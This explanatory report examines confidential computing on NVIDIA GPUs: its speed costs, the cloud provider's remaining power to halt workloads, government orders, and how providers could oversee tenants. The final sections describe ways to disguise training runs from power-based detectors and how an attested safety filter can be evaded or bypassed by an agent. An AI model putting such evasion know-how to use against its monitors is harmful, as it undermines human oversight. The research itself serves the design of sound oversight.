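Amazon seems content with this approach. *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026) announced that customers could rent NVIDIA's newest racks from AWS. NVIDIA designed the chips in those racks for rack-scale confidential computing. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive named Nitro's security that same day as a reason to run NVIDIA workloads on AWS. AWS therefore rents out chips that support CC mode but doesn't offer that mode to tenants.

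### Services that use confidential GPUs

Meta's Private Processing is the service most similar to Apple's. WhatsApp encrypts messages between users' phones, so Meta cannot normally read them, but an AI model that summarises a chat has to read it. Private Processing runs the model in CVMs with GPUs in CC mode, and Meta says that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can see the messages. Meta is both the tenant and the provider, so the protection is meant to keep out its own staff.

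Google Distributed Cloud uses confidential GPUs to run Google's Gemini models on Blackwell servers, which can be installed on-site wherever a customer keeps its sensitive data. IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026) describes it as a preview in which the infrastructure's operators cannot see or alter prompts and fine-tuning data (the examples a customer uses to adapt a model). Google presumably also wants to keep Gemini's weights from whoever holds the servers, but the article contains no explicit promise of this.

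VAST Data, a data-storage company, promises to protect the model's weights. Its DataEnclave, announced in 2026, decrypts a model and a customer's data only after attestation. The customer keeps the keys to the data and the developer keeps the keys to the model, so the operator can't read the data or the model. This would suit a hospital that needed to run a secret model on its own premises, but so far the evidence for it is the company's announcement.

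Putting the model in a protected machine doesn't protect the whole service. Microsoft warns that gateways, logs, caches and scheduling records can sit outside the protected area and may contain the text of a prompt. With NVIDIA and a company called Protopia AI, Microsoft designed a way to transform the prompt on the customer's side into a form that only a specially adapted model can use, so that components outside the protected area handle the transformed version. Unlike with ordinary encryption, the model computes directly on the transformed prompt, so the strength of the protection depends on how hard the transformation is to reverse.

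### Where the slowdown comes from

A GPU in confidential computing (CC) mode does arithmetic at nearly its normal speed. It loses time when it exchanges data or commands with the CPU or other GPUs.

The most obvious delay is in copying data. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes a second from main memory to a B200 in CC mode, compared with 51.6 without it. In another test, large copies reached only about 10 gigabytes a second, because only one CPU core at a time encrypts data for each GPU. At 3.5 gigabytes a second, copying one GPU's share of Kimi's weights (37 gibibytes) would take about 11 seconds instead of less than one. Users would not notice this, because a service loads its model once and then leaves it on the GPU. Software that constantly moves data between main memory and the GPU would slow down much more.

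Launching work causes a less obvious delay. The CPU gives a GPU its work as many small jobs, known as kernels, and each launch takes longer in CC mode because the command has to travel over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds for each launch in normal mode and 15.7 in CC mode. A language model needs a new round of launches for every token it writes, so

extra time per step ≈ number of launches × 12 microseconds

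One test used a model with 9 billion weights on vLLM, a popular serving program. It made about 185 launches per step, which was expected to add 2.2 milliseconds. The measured step time rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, and the model wrote a third fewer tokens per second.

Large models lose proportionally less speed because the number of launches depends mostly on how many layers a model has, not on how much arithmetic each layer needs. The same delay would slow a larger model by only about 5% if it made the same 185 launches but took 45 milliseconds per step. Serving more users at once also reduces the proportional slowdown, since each launch then does more work.

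Developers can also use CUDA graphs to record a sequence of jobs and launch it as one. In a test program with 181 launches per step, this cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

The largest delay is in the serving software. Normally the CPU copies each new token from the GPU while the GPU works on the next one. In CC mode the program has to wait for this copy, and the GPU sits idle. SGLang, another popular serving program, lost between 34% and 39% of its speed this way with a model of 8 billion weights. Moving the copy to a separate worker removed nearly all the loss, but Asad and Grunseid found that the standard versions of these programs did not yet include the change.

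### Who measured it

Everyone who has published the main measurements has a reason to want the slowdown to be small. Zhu, Yin and colleagues, who wrote *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), mostly worked at Phala, whose business depends on confidential computing. They also had a grant from the computing company io.net, where one of them worked. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and NVIDIA sells the GPUs.

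| Testers | Set-up | Loss of speed when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 or H200; models of 8, 14 and 70 billion weights | From none to 9% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200; 72 billion weights; modified software | Around 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s; 229 billion weights; modified software | About 3% for long answers, 14% for short ones |
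| NVIDIA | B300 server; 397 billion weights; modified software | 1.0% to 7.5% |

The Hopper study is often cited for the claim that large models lose almost no speed. Its figures fit the explanation above. On the H100, CC mode added about 0.6 milliseconds per token to the smallest model and 0.7 to the middle one. But the 70-billion-weight model, which the researchers had compressed to fit on one GPU, wrote only 2.5 tokens a second, or one every 400 milliseconds, so a delay of less than a millisecond is lost in measurement noise. A faster version of the same model would have shown a larger percentage loss.

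The study also found that users of small models waited 18% to 26% longer for the first token, an increase of about a hundredth of a second at most.

NVIDIA advertises inference, the running of a finished model, at "up to 98%" of normal speed. It tested 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. Two reached 98%, and the average was about 96%. NVIDIA also recorded the time to the first token, where the Hopper study found the largest slowdowns, but left it out of its published table.

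Asad and Grunseid are more convincing because they published their bad results too. They compared the same server with and without protection, and showed which settings produced which slowdowns. On eight GPUs, the remaining slowdown comes mainly from encrypting NVLink, which reduced bandwidth by 11% to 18%. The GPUs exchange the most data while they read the prompt, and longer answers make that stage a smaller share of the total time, so the slowdown fell from 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens to 1.1% for answers of 2,048. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, so the smallest differences are unreliable.

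They also found that CC mode uses only 700 megabytes of a B200's memory and does not increase its power use. For a service that writes long answers with well-tuned software, a few percent more GPUs should make up for the lost speed. A company that switches on CC mode and changes nothing else could need 50% more GPUs.

### Training on several GPUs

CC mode slows training more than inference because the GPUs have to combine their results at every training step. Asad and Grunseid trained a model with 41 billion weights on eight B200s, and CC mode increased the time per step by 13%, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds. A different type of model, with 43 billion weights, slowed by 11%. They give 10% to 13% as the general slowdown, but the first model slowed by 24% when they trained it in a more compact number format. The compact format makes the arithmetic faster, so communication takes up a larger share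 of each step.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported much larger slowdowns for the previous generation of GPUs. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, they found that training steps on four protected GPUs took eight times as long on average as on unprotected ones, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case.

In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and works on different examples. After each step, the GPUs have to add up their corrections to the weights, usually by passing pieces around a ring. With *N* GPUs, this takes 2 × (*N* − 1) rounds, so four GPUs need six. If data is protected only inside each GPU, then in every round each GPU has to encrypt and authenticate the piece it sends, and check and decrypt the piece it receives. Adding GPUs adds rounds, and larger models have more corrections to send.

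On Blackwell, encryption on the NVLink connections replaces this slow process, so the eightfold figure is out of date for training within one server. H100 owners still have to choose between the slow process and Protected PCIe, which lets eight GPUs communicate at full speed but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. In training, that traffic includes the corrections to the weights. Vera Rubin should extend encrypted NVLink to a rack of 72 GPUs, but nobody outside NVIDIA seems to have published training speeds for a protected rack.

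### Training on thousands of GPUs

The largest training runs use many thousands of GPUs, far more than one server or rack can hold, so the servers exchange data over the provider's network. They usually do this with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read a GPU's memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that CC mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA. The network card is outside the protected area, so letting it read GPU memory would break the protection.

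Data for another server must therefore go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and then to the other GPU. The transfers between GPU and CPU at both ends use the slow encrypted path, which reaches about 10 gigabytes a second at best. The network cards in a DGX H100 can carry 50 gigabytes a second for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers, but the loss would probably be far greater than the 10% to 13% they found within one server.

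The same obstacle affects some large inference services, which process prompts on one group of servers and generate the answers on another. They have to move the model's working memory between the two groups quickly, and CC mode makes that difficult.

The provider runs the network, so the tenant also has to encrypt data sent between CPUs rather than rely on the provider's encryption. CoreWeave, for instance, encrypts the links of its backbone network with a standard called MACsec. This protects each link against wiretapping, but CoreWeave's equipment decrypts the data at both ends.

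Even if the lab encrypts everything, the provider can see which servers communicate, when, and roughly how much data they exchange. Training has a regular rhythm, so this could reveal how long each step takes and when the lab saves a copy of the model. The lab would also have to attest every server, including replacements for any that fail. One compromised server could expose its part of the weights, or all of them in data-parallel training.

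Rack-scale protection would reduce the number of boundaries but not remove them. Google says it can connect up to 80,000 Rubin GPUs at one site, according to IT-Online. That would be more than 1,100 racks, with the provider's network between them. A more complete solution, which Asad and Grunseid present as a future possibility, would bring the network cards into the protected area using TDISP, the standard for attaching devices to a CVM. Both the network cards and the GPUs would have to support TDISP.

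No AI developer is publicly known to have trained a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in CC mode. The products on sale would make this very hard, because Azure's confidential GPU machines have one GPU each and Google doesn't let customers join its confidential GPU machines into clusters. Adapting a smaller model to a customer's private data is much more realistic, because the work can fit on one GPU or one server.

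If a lab rents all its computing power, it might train a model on a provider's ordinary machines and then serve it from confidential ones. CC mode can then hide users' prompts from that provider, but the provider could have copied the weights during training.

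## What can the owner of the machines still stop?

A cloud provider can still stop a tenant's workload at any time, even where confidential computing keeps the provider from reading it or altering it unnoticed. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD all exclude such interruptions from what they promise to prevent.

### Whose availability the chips protect

In his white paper on the H100, Nertney writes that the hypervisor can cut off the tenant's network or disconnect the GPU's power, and that no software can block either one. He gives both as examples of attacks outside NVIDIA's threat model. Gu and colleagues write that anyone who controls the host can deny service "at will".

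Intel states that protecting a CVM against denial of service by the hypervisor "is not a security objective" of TDX. According to Intel's security specification for Linux, this is because the hypervisor fully controls the CVM's resources and can deny them by default (Intel). Google engineers Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* that the host can even starve the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates CVMs.

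In a 2020 white paper, also titled *AMD SEV-SNP*, AMD guarantees the provider that the hypervisor can always regain control of the machine, for example through a hardware timer, and can end a VM at any time without the VM's consent. AMD doesn't guarantee the VM any minimum running time, because a malicious hypervisor could refuse to run it.

AMD has a good reason to let cloud providers stop VMs. Providers rent machines to strangers, and a VM they could not stop could take over a server. A provider needs this ability even more when it cannot see what a tenant is doing.

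Protection against tampering can give the host another way to stop a CVM. If something has corrupted a CVM's private memory, Intel's integrity check fails when the CVM next reads that memory, and the processor terminates the CVM. The other VMs on the machine keep running.

### Why engineering cannot remove this power

The provider can still stop a workload because it supplies the power, cooling, processor time and network connection that a GPU needs for as long as it works. Encryption can protect the tenant's data from the provider, since a copy is useless without the key and the tenant can keep the key somewhere else, but the tenant has no similar way to protect its supply of electricity.

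Chipmakers could take away some of the provider's controls, for instance by designing processors that guarantee each CVM a share of processor time. But the provider would then struggle to remove a tenant that stopped paying or attacked other customers, and it could still defeat the guarantee by unplugging the server.

Ten thousand GPUs in DGX H100 servers would fill 1,250 machines, which draw about 12.5 megawatts at roughly 10 kilowatts each, before cooling. A tenant that supplied and guarded its own power at that scale would be running its own data center.

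The practical defence is to have another owner's machines ready. Confidential computing helps indirectly, because a lab that would trust only one company with its unencrypted weights can use several if its key server verifies each machine's attestation.

### What happens to a protected workload

| What the provider does | Effect on the workload | What the provider gains | What the tenant loses |
|---|---|---|---|
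| Cuts the power | The CVM and GPU lose their data and keys | No weights | Work since the last saved copy, and the machine |
| Resets the GPU | The GPU wipes its memory and keys | An empty GPU | The model on that GPU, until it attests and reloads |
| Stops running the CVM, or cuts its network | Work freezes or loses contact with users | No weights | Time and service |
| Refuses to start the machine | The model stays encrypted in storage | No weights | The service |
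| Offers the machine only with CC mode off | Attestation fails and the key server withholds the key | No weights, unless the tenant sends them anyway | The service, or the secrecy of the model |

Cutting the power does not help a provider get the weights. Main memory may briefly hold its contents after a shutdown, but they are encrypted. To record a CVM's memory traffic with an interposer, a provider would have to keep the machine running.

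Freezing a CVM is less drastic than shutting it down because the provider can resume the work later. The provider can also run only some of the CVM's virtual processors, or slow everything on the server by capping its power. The tenant would notice the delay but would find it hard to prove that the provider caused it deliberately.

Training is especially easy to disrupt. The provider may need to reset only one GPU, because a missing GPU can hold up thousands of others until the software replaces it or continues without it.

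The last row of the table is the most dangerous for a secret model. A tenant cannot turn on CC mode from inside its VM. If the provider offers only unprotected machines, the tenant must either go without them or give up its protection.

### Halting a run on 10,000 GPUs

Suppose a lab trains a model with a trillion weights on 10,000 GPUs for 90 days. Nobody sells a protected cluster of that size today, but the arithmetic would be the same. Every hour, the lab's software saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume training, and encrypts it with a key the provider does not have.

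On day 60, the provider halts the run just before the next save. The lab loses

10,000 GPUs × 1 hour = 10,000 GPU-hours

of work. It has used 14.4 million GPU-hours by then, so it loses less than 0.1% of them. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the lost work cost $30,000.

The loss is this small only if the lab has a copy of the checkpoint outside the provider's storage and other GPUs to run it on:

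| What the lab has elsewhere | What the halt costs |
|---|---|
| The latest checkpoint and 10,000 GPUs | At most 10,000 GPU-hours, plus the time to set up |
| The latest checkpoint and 2,000 GPUs | The same work, but the remaining 30 days of training take 150 |
| The latest checkpoint and no GPUs | The run stops until the lab finds some |
| 10,000 GPUs and no checkpoint | All 14.4 million GPU-hours |

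The 150-day figure assumes that the model fits on the smaller cluster and that speed falls in proportion to the number of GPUs.

Keeping a copy elsewhere takes a lot of bandwidth. Training software commonly stores two running averages for each weight as well as the weight itself. At 4 bytes per number, a checkpoint of this model would take 12 terabytes, and sending one out every hour would need a steady 27 gigabits a second over the provider's network. Sending one every six hours would need about 4.4 gigabits a second. If the provider then locked the lab out of its storage, the lab could lose up to 60,000 GPU-hours, or 0.4% of the work.

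Repeated interruptions would do more damage. The provider can probably tell from the traffic when the lab saves a checkpoint. If it reset one GPU shortly before each save, the run would keep restarting from the same checkpoint. The lab could save more often, or at irregular times, but each save takes some time away from training.

The provider could also return an old checkpoint instead of the newest one. An old file still decrypts correctly, so the lab should record the newest checkpoint's hash outside the provider's cloud.

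A lab that only serves a finished model has less to lose, because it already has the weights. But its users lose the service immediately, and the lab needs spare GPUs elsewhere to restore it.

### Two orders from a government

A government that wanted to act against a lab could order the lab's cloud provider to hand over the lab's model or shut it down.

| Order to the provider | Ordinary GPU server | Server in CC mode |
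|---|---|---|
| Hand over the model | The provider copies the weights from memory | The provider has only encrypted files to hand over |
| Shut the model down | The provider stops the machines | The provider stops the machines |

In the United States, the CLOUD Act of 2018 governs many demands for data held by technology companies. Providers must disclose electronic data in their control wherever they store it, according to the US Department of Justice. Orders can cover anything in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. An order would therefore reach the lab's encrypted files, but not a key that the lab keeps elsewhere.

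According to JD Supra, the Department reads the Act as creating no new power to make providers decrypt communications, but not stopping them from doing so voluntarily. The Act also allows agreements with other governments about access to data. According to Morrison Foerster's *The CLOUD Act One Year Later*, these agreements can neither require decryption nor prevent a government from ordering it.

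A provider that holds both the files and the key can decrypt the files if it chooses to, or if another law requires it. If only the lab has the key, the government would have to go to the lab, which could contest the demand. The government might instead order the provider to attack the machine, for example with a memory interposer. That would be far more unusual than demanding files, but CC mode might not withstand the attack.

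A government can stop a model quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice. By the next day, it had disabled both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

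The department sent this letter to the developer, not a cloud provider. But LBC (2026) reported that Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". A government could order Amazon to do this directly without Anthropic's cooperation, and CC mode would not prevent it.

The legal basis for the letter was doubtful. Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that the department had never before treated access to a model as an export, and that three of its advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 said access to cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department may have lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. On 26 June, the department exempted some trusted partners from the rules on Mythos 5, but not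 from those on Fable 5.

The models went offline long before any court could settle these questions. A court or a government can reverse a shutdown, but nobody can reliably take back a copy of the weights. CC mode therefore protects against an order to copy the weights, which would do permanent damage, but a lab could still go bankrupt while waiting for a court to lift a shutdown order.

### Trading service for keys

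A provider that cannot read a model could try to use its power to stop the model to gain access. It could halt the lab's machines and offer to restart them if the lab released the decryption key or agreed to run with CC mode off. The lab would have to weigh the secrecy of its model against

cost of refusing ≈ daily loss × days needed to move elsewhere

A lab that earned $100 million a day, a little less than Anthropic's reported pace in May 2026, would lose about $750 million by refusing a provider's demand if a quarter of its service ran on that provider's machines and it needed 30 days to replace them. A lab might well accept that loss to protect its best model, but a smaller company that could not survive a month without its only provider might give in.

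Without making a threat, the provider could say that its protected machines were sold out and offer ordinary ones. Google already doesn't let customers reserve its confidential H100 machines, so a tenant would struggle to tell a real shortage from an invented one.

Anthropic's lease with SpaceX shows how dependent a leading lab can become on a competitor's machines. In May 2026, Anthropic leased Colossus 1, a data center with roughly 220,000 GPUs, from SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. In *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, Roytburg (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the contract contained such a clause. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, the programmer Willison (2026) presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted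 as harm, and called this a new kind of supply chain risk.

Musk later said the lease ran for 180 days, after which either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX "might need it back at some point" (The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*). SpaceX also mentioned the 90 days' notice in its stock-market filing, but not the 180-day term (The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*).

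By October, SpaceX and Anthropic had signed agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, running until 2029. Either company can leave with 90 days' notice after the initial terms, which end in January and March 2027, according to a Russian-language report on Anthropic's filing, *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска будет обслуживать Anthropic* (2026). None of these reports suggests that SpaceX has asked for Anthropic's keys or weights.

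Several things make it harder to turn a shutdown into access:

- The provider loses income too. Leasing out computing power brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and Anthropic reportedly pays about $3.1 billion a month (TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can’t compete*). But when GPUs are scarce, a provider can quickly rent them to someone else, and that is also when the tenant would find it hardest to move.
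- The provider has to reveal what it wants. A lab may never discover that someone has copied its weights, but a lab facing a demand for its key can sue, or warn other customers.
- Giving up the key buys the lab only a promise. The provider could copy the weights and then halt the machines again.
- The lab can prepare other machines. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead.

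A lab can also make itself unable to give in. It could keep the key in hardware that releases it only to attested machines, and require an outside party's approval to change the release rules. Sealing the weights from the start of training, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for dangerous models, would go further. The lab would then risk losing the model if the hardware holding the key failed, so it would need a backup with equally strict rules.

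These limits work much better against a company than against a government. A government does not depend on the lab's rent, and it can give several providers the same order at once, which would leave the lab with no other provider to move to.

### Withholding keys and revoking certificates

The tenant can stop its own model by withholding the key, which matters most when a lab's model runs on a customer's premises, where the lab cannot switch off the machines. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, as Help Net Security describes it, serves this purpose.

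If the lab withholds a key, the model cannot start again, but a machine already running it has the key or the decrypted weights in memory. To stop it sooner, the lab could write the program to request permission every hour and erase the weights if it gets no reply. The customer could not remove this rule without changing the program's measurement. However, anyone who controlled the network could then stop the model by blocking the requests. Withholding a key would also not affect weights already copied out of the protected area.

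The chipmaker can stop protected work by revoking a certificate, because the GPU then fails attestation, as Nertney explains. NVIDIA could revoke one GPU's certificate, or one higher up the chain, which would affect many GPUs at once. Similarly, after Intel fixes a flaw in its CPUs, it can make attestation reports show that machines still running the old version are less secure, as Swidowski and colleagues explain. A key server that accepts only fully updated machines would then refuse them keys until the provider installed the fix.

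Both companies need the power to revoke certificates to protect tenants from known flaws. A government could also order them to use it against a particular provider or country, but a model already running would continue until its tenant next checked the machine. A GPU with a revoked certificate can still work with CC mode off, so revocation stops only tenants who insist on protection.

A remote off switch inside the chip would be far more powerful. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged security risks of this kind in its H20 chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain kill switches or back doors, and the regulator published no evidence with its accusation.

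## If the provider cannot look inside, who notices misuse?

A protected GPU hides a criminal's work from the cloud provider just as it hides a hospital's. If someone uses a lab's model to plan a cyberattack, the lab can still notice, because its own program decrypts the prompts inside the CVM and can screen them there. But if the tenant itself is planning the attack, nobody else can read the workload. This is the main objection to shutting the provider out, because some proposals for regulating AI rely on the provider to notice such tenants.

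### Cloud providers as overseers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) was the first full statement of this idea. It compares cloud providers with banks and airlines, which governments already require to identify their customers, keep records and sometimes turn people away. Under its scheme, a provider would help secure AI models, record who uses how much computing power, check what developers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules.

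The scheme covers only customers with enough computing power for the most advanced models. At the time, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, which the researchers estimate would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Later US proposals have mostly dealt with who the customer is. In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers (*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*). The policy database AGORA lists the rule as not finalised in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which draws on a copy from March 2025. A draft House bill, *Know Your Customer Rules for U.S. Cloud Computing Companies* (2026), would introduce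 similar checks to find out whether certain foreign entities are training AI models in US data centers.

A US chip export rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data center that rents computing power to companies based in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau, if those companies get access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure of chip speed. That is about 750 H100s, or 94 DGX servers, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers must keep records of how the data center checks who owns its customers. Missing information counts as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced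 Computing* (2026).

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge because, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, the rule breaks with the Commerce Department's earlier advice. The department's June letter to Anthropic is open to challenge for the same reason. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would give BIS clear authority over remote access (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November (Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*).

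CC mode hardly interferes with rules like these, because a provider can still check a customer's owners and count the GPUs it rents. But the new rule requires no licence for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, though companies must report that they are using the exemption (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026)). If a customer used CC mode, the data center would have to take the customer's word that its program was a recommender system.

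### What a provider can still see

Heim and colleagues sorted the information that a provider could use for oversight into categories. The table adds the effect of CC mode.

| Information | Use in oversight | With CC mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, owners, payment details and internet addresses | Identifying the customer | Visible |
| Number and type of GPUs, hours rented | Calculating the most computing the customer could have done | Visible |
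| Power draw, volume and timing of network traffic | Telling training from other work | Visible |
| Activity of each GPU's cores and memory | The same, in more detail | Mostly hidden, because CC mode switches off the performance counters |
| Code, weights, training data, prompts and answers | Finding out what the work is for | Hidden |

The second row is enough to estimate the size of a customer's workload:

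operations ≈ number of GPUs × peak operations per second × seconds rented × average utilisation

A provider can work out a customer's total compute use from its own billing records. That total is an upper limit for any one job, because the customer could have divided it among many.

The loss in the last row is smaller than it looks, because providers that rent out machines don't normally inspect their customers' code and data. According to Heim and colleagues, providers' terms allow inspection only with the customer's permission, to keep the machines running, or when legally compelled. CC mode turns that policy into a technical barrier, which mainly affects these exceptions. For example, Heim and colleagues mention laws that require providers to detect and report child sexual abuse material, but a provider can't search a CVM's memory for such images, even with a court order.

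Providers that run the model themselves usually have more access. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, notes that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers inference inside a TEE through its API. On those services, the hardware does not prevent the provider from screening prompts.

### Telling training from inference

A customer that rents tens of thousands of linked GPUs for three months is probably training a large model. With smaller clusters, the provider would need other evidence, and power draw is the most promising.

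The regular rhythm of training also shows in power use, because GPUs draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Inference has no steady rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that looks for the training rhythm in readings from a single meter for a whole data center. The rhythm drifts as GPUs slow down or overheat, so the program uses a method from sonar for tracking a drifting signal. It detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

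Of eight ways tested to hide a training run, only varying the amount of work wildly from one step to the next defeated the program in short recordings. This hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of such runs. Small test models trained this way also needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same quality.

These results come from simulated power data, and other work with a regular cycle also sets off the detector. With a 1% false-alarm rate for each of the day's 288 five-minute periods, an innocent customer would trigger about three alarms a day. The stricter whole-day test wrongly flags one run in a thousand, which would still be awkward if every alarm went to a regulator.

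Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used real hardware, but only one GPU, an H200. They clamped a probe around its power cables and recorded five seconds at a time while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not been trained on. Much of the evidence came from a brief dip in power when training updates the weights.

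The researchers then disguised training in four ways, which cut its speed by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise with a classifier trained on the other three, and caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The hardest to catch mixed ordinary inference with occasional updates to a small add-on to the model, a kind of training known as LoRA that takes little compute. The classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98% of the time after the researchers added a rule that looked for the dip.

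A provider could also use the GPU's own readings of its power, temperature and activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used such readings to detect training with 98.2% accuracy, but their detection rate fell to 42.6% against the disguise that was hardest to detect. In CC mode, the driver that reports these readings runs inside the tenant's CVM, so the tenant could falsify them. A meter on the power supply avoids this problem. CC mode also changes the timing of transfers and launches, so a provider would need to train its classifier on machines in that mode.

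Confidential computing (CC) mode would also stop the provider from running some other proposed tests. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), suggest checking whether the weights in memory change, which happens during training but not inference. In CC mode, only the tenant's own software could run that test.

Even a perfect classifier would not reveal what a workload is for, because a model probably draws much the same power whether it is helping a company find vulnerabilities in its own network or a criminal find them in someone else's.

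### One large run or several small ones

A developer could try to stay below a reporting threshold by splitting a training run into pieces. Heim and colleagues call this structuring, after breaking up bank deposits to avoid a report. They think a single provider could detect structuring fairly easily, because it can see which of its servers exchange data. If the customer trains in stages under different accounts, the provider can look at the rate of computing as well as the total.

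Splitting a run among several providers is harder to catch because each provider sees only its own part. Heim and colleagues argue that the threshold can make splitting difficult. If it is a little above the size of today's largest runs, and the next generation needs ten times as much computing, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough GPUs. This works for a threshold of 60,000 GPUs over 90 days, but much less well for the 750-GPU limit in the November rule, because a company that wanted 3,000 GPUs could rent 600 from each of five data centers.

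The rule counts "linked data centers" together if they share computing resources or workloads, but the link could be difficult to prove. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes INTELLECT-1, a model that its developers trained over the internet, synchronising its parts only once every 38 minutes. Traffic that infrequent is easy to miss or disguise, and providers would probably have to compare records to spot it. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends adding evidence from outside the machines, including whistleblowers, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

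CC mode makes it a little harder to tell whether two supposedly unrelated customers are connected. A provider that could read memory could check whether both held the same weights. Without that access, it has to find out whether the same people own both companies.

### Proving that a monitor is running

Attestation offers a way to check a workload's behaviour without exposing it. The tenant includes a monitor in the software that the processor measures, and the provider or a regulator checks the measurement. Heim and colleagues mentioned this possibility in 2024 but wrote that the techniques "have yet to be fully validated".

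Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a small working example. They wanted the users of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, to be able to confirm that its developer really ran a safety filter:

1. The developer puts the agent inside a public wrapper program, which passes messages through a public filter.
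2. The wrapper starts in a TEE, which measures it. The developer's private agent loads afterwards and is not part of the measurement.
3. When a user sends a message, the wrapper runs the agent and the filter. It then obtains a signed report containing its own measurement and a hash of the message and the reply.
4. The user calculates the expected measurement from the public code and checks that the report matches it and the reply.

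The system ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, with Meta's Llama Guard 3 as one of the filters. The checks caught every attempt to tamper with the filter's code, the report or the reply. The filter and the agent took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary machine, and the larger machine they needed cost about 18 times as much per hour.

A cloud provider could adapt the design. It would agree on a wrapper with the tenant, check the measurement in the CPU's report before connecting the machine to the internet, and receive an hourly count of flagged requests but not their text. If the counts stopped, the provider could shut the machine down. The wrapper could also enforce a limit, such as a maximum number of requests per user, or load only a recommender system.

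Forging an attestation report would be harder for a tenant than for a provider, because the TEE.fail attack requires physical access to a server, which a cloud tenant doesn't have. If the tenant used a key stolen from a machine elsewhere, the provider could notice that the report came from a processor it didn't own. A regulator checking the company that owns the machines would not have this advantage.

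The proof shows only that the filter ran. In the team's tests, Llama Guard caught 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of those it flagged were harmless. The filter is public, so a dishonest developer can also test wording against it until something passes. An agent that could run its own commands inside the TEE might bypass the filter. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the result as proof of safety.

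A secret filter would be harder to practise evading, but the tenant would have to run code it could not inspect next to its weights. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that a monitor with more access carries a greater risk of a leak. They also doubt that a report from one chip would give an auditor enough information about a model that runs on many. A tenant could run harmless work on a monitored machine and misuse another, so the provider would have to require the monitor on every machine the tenant rents.

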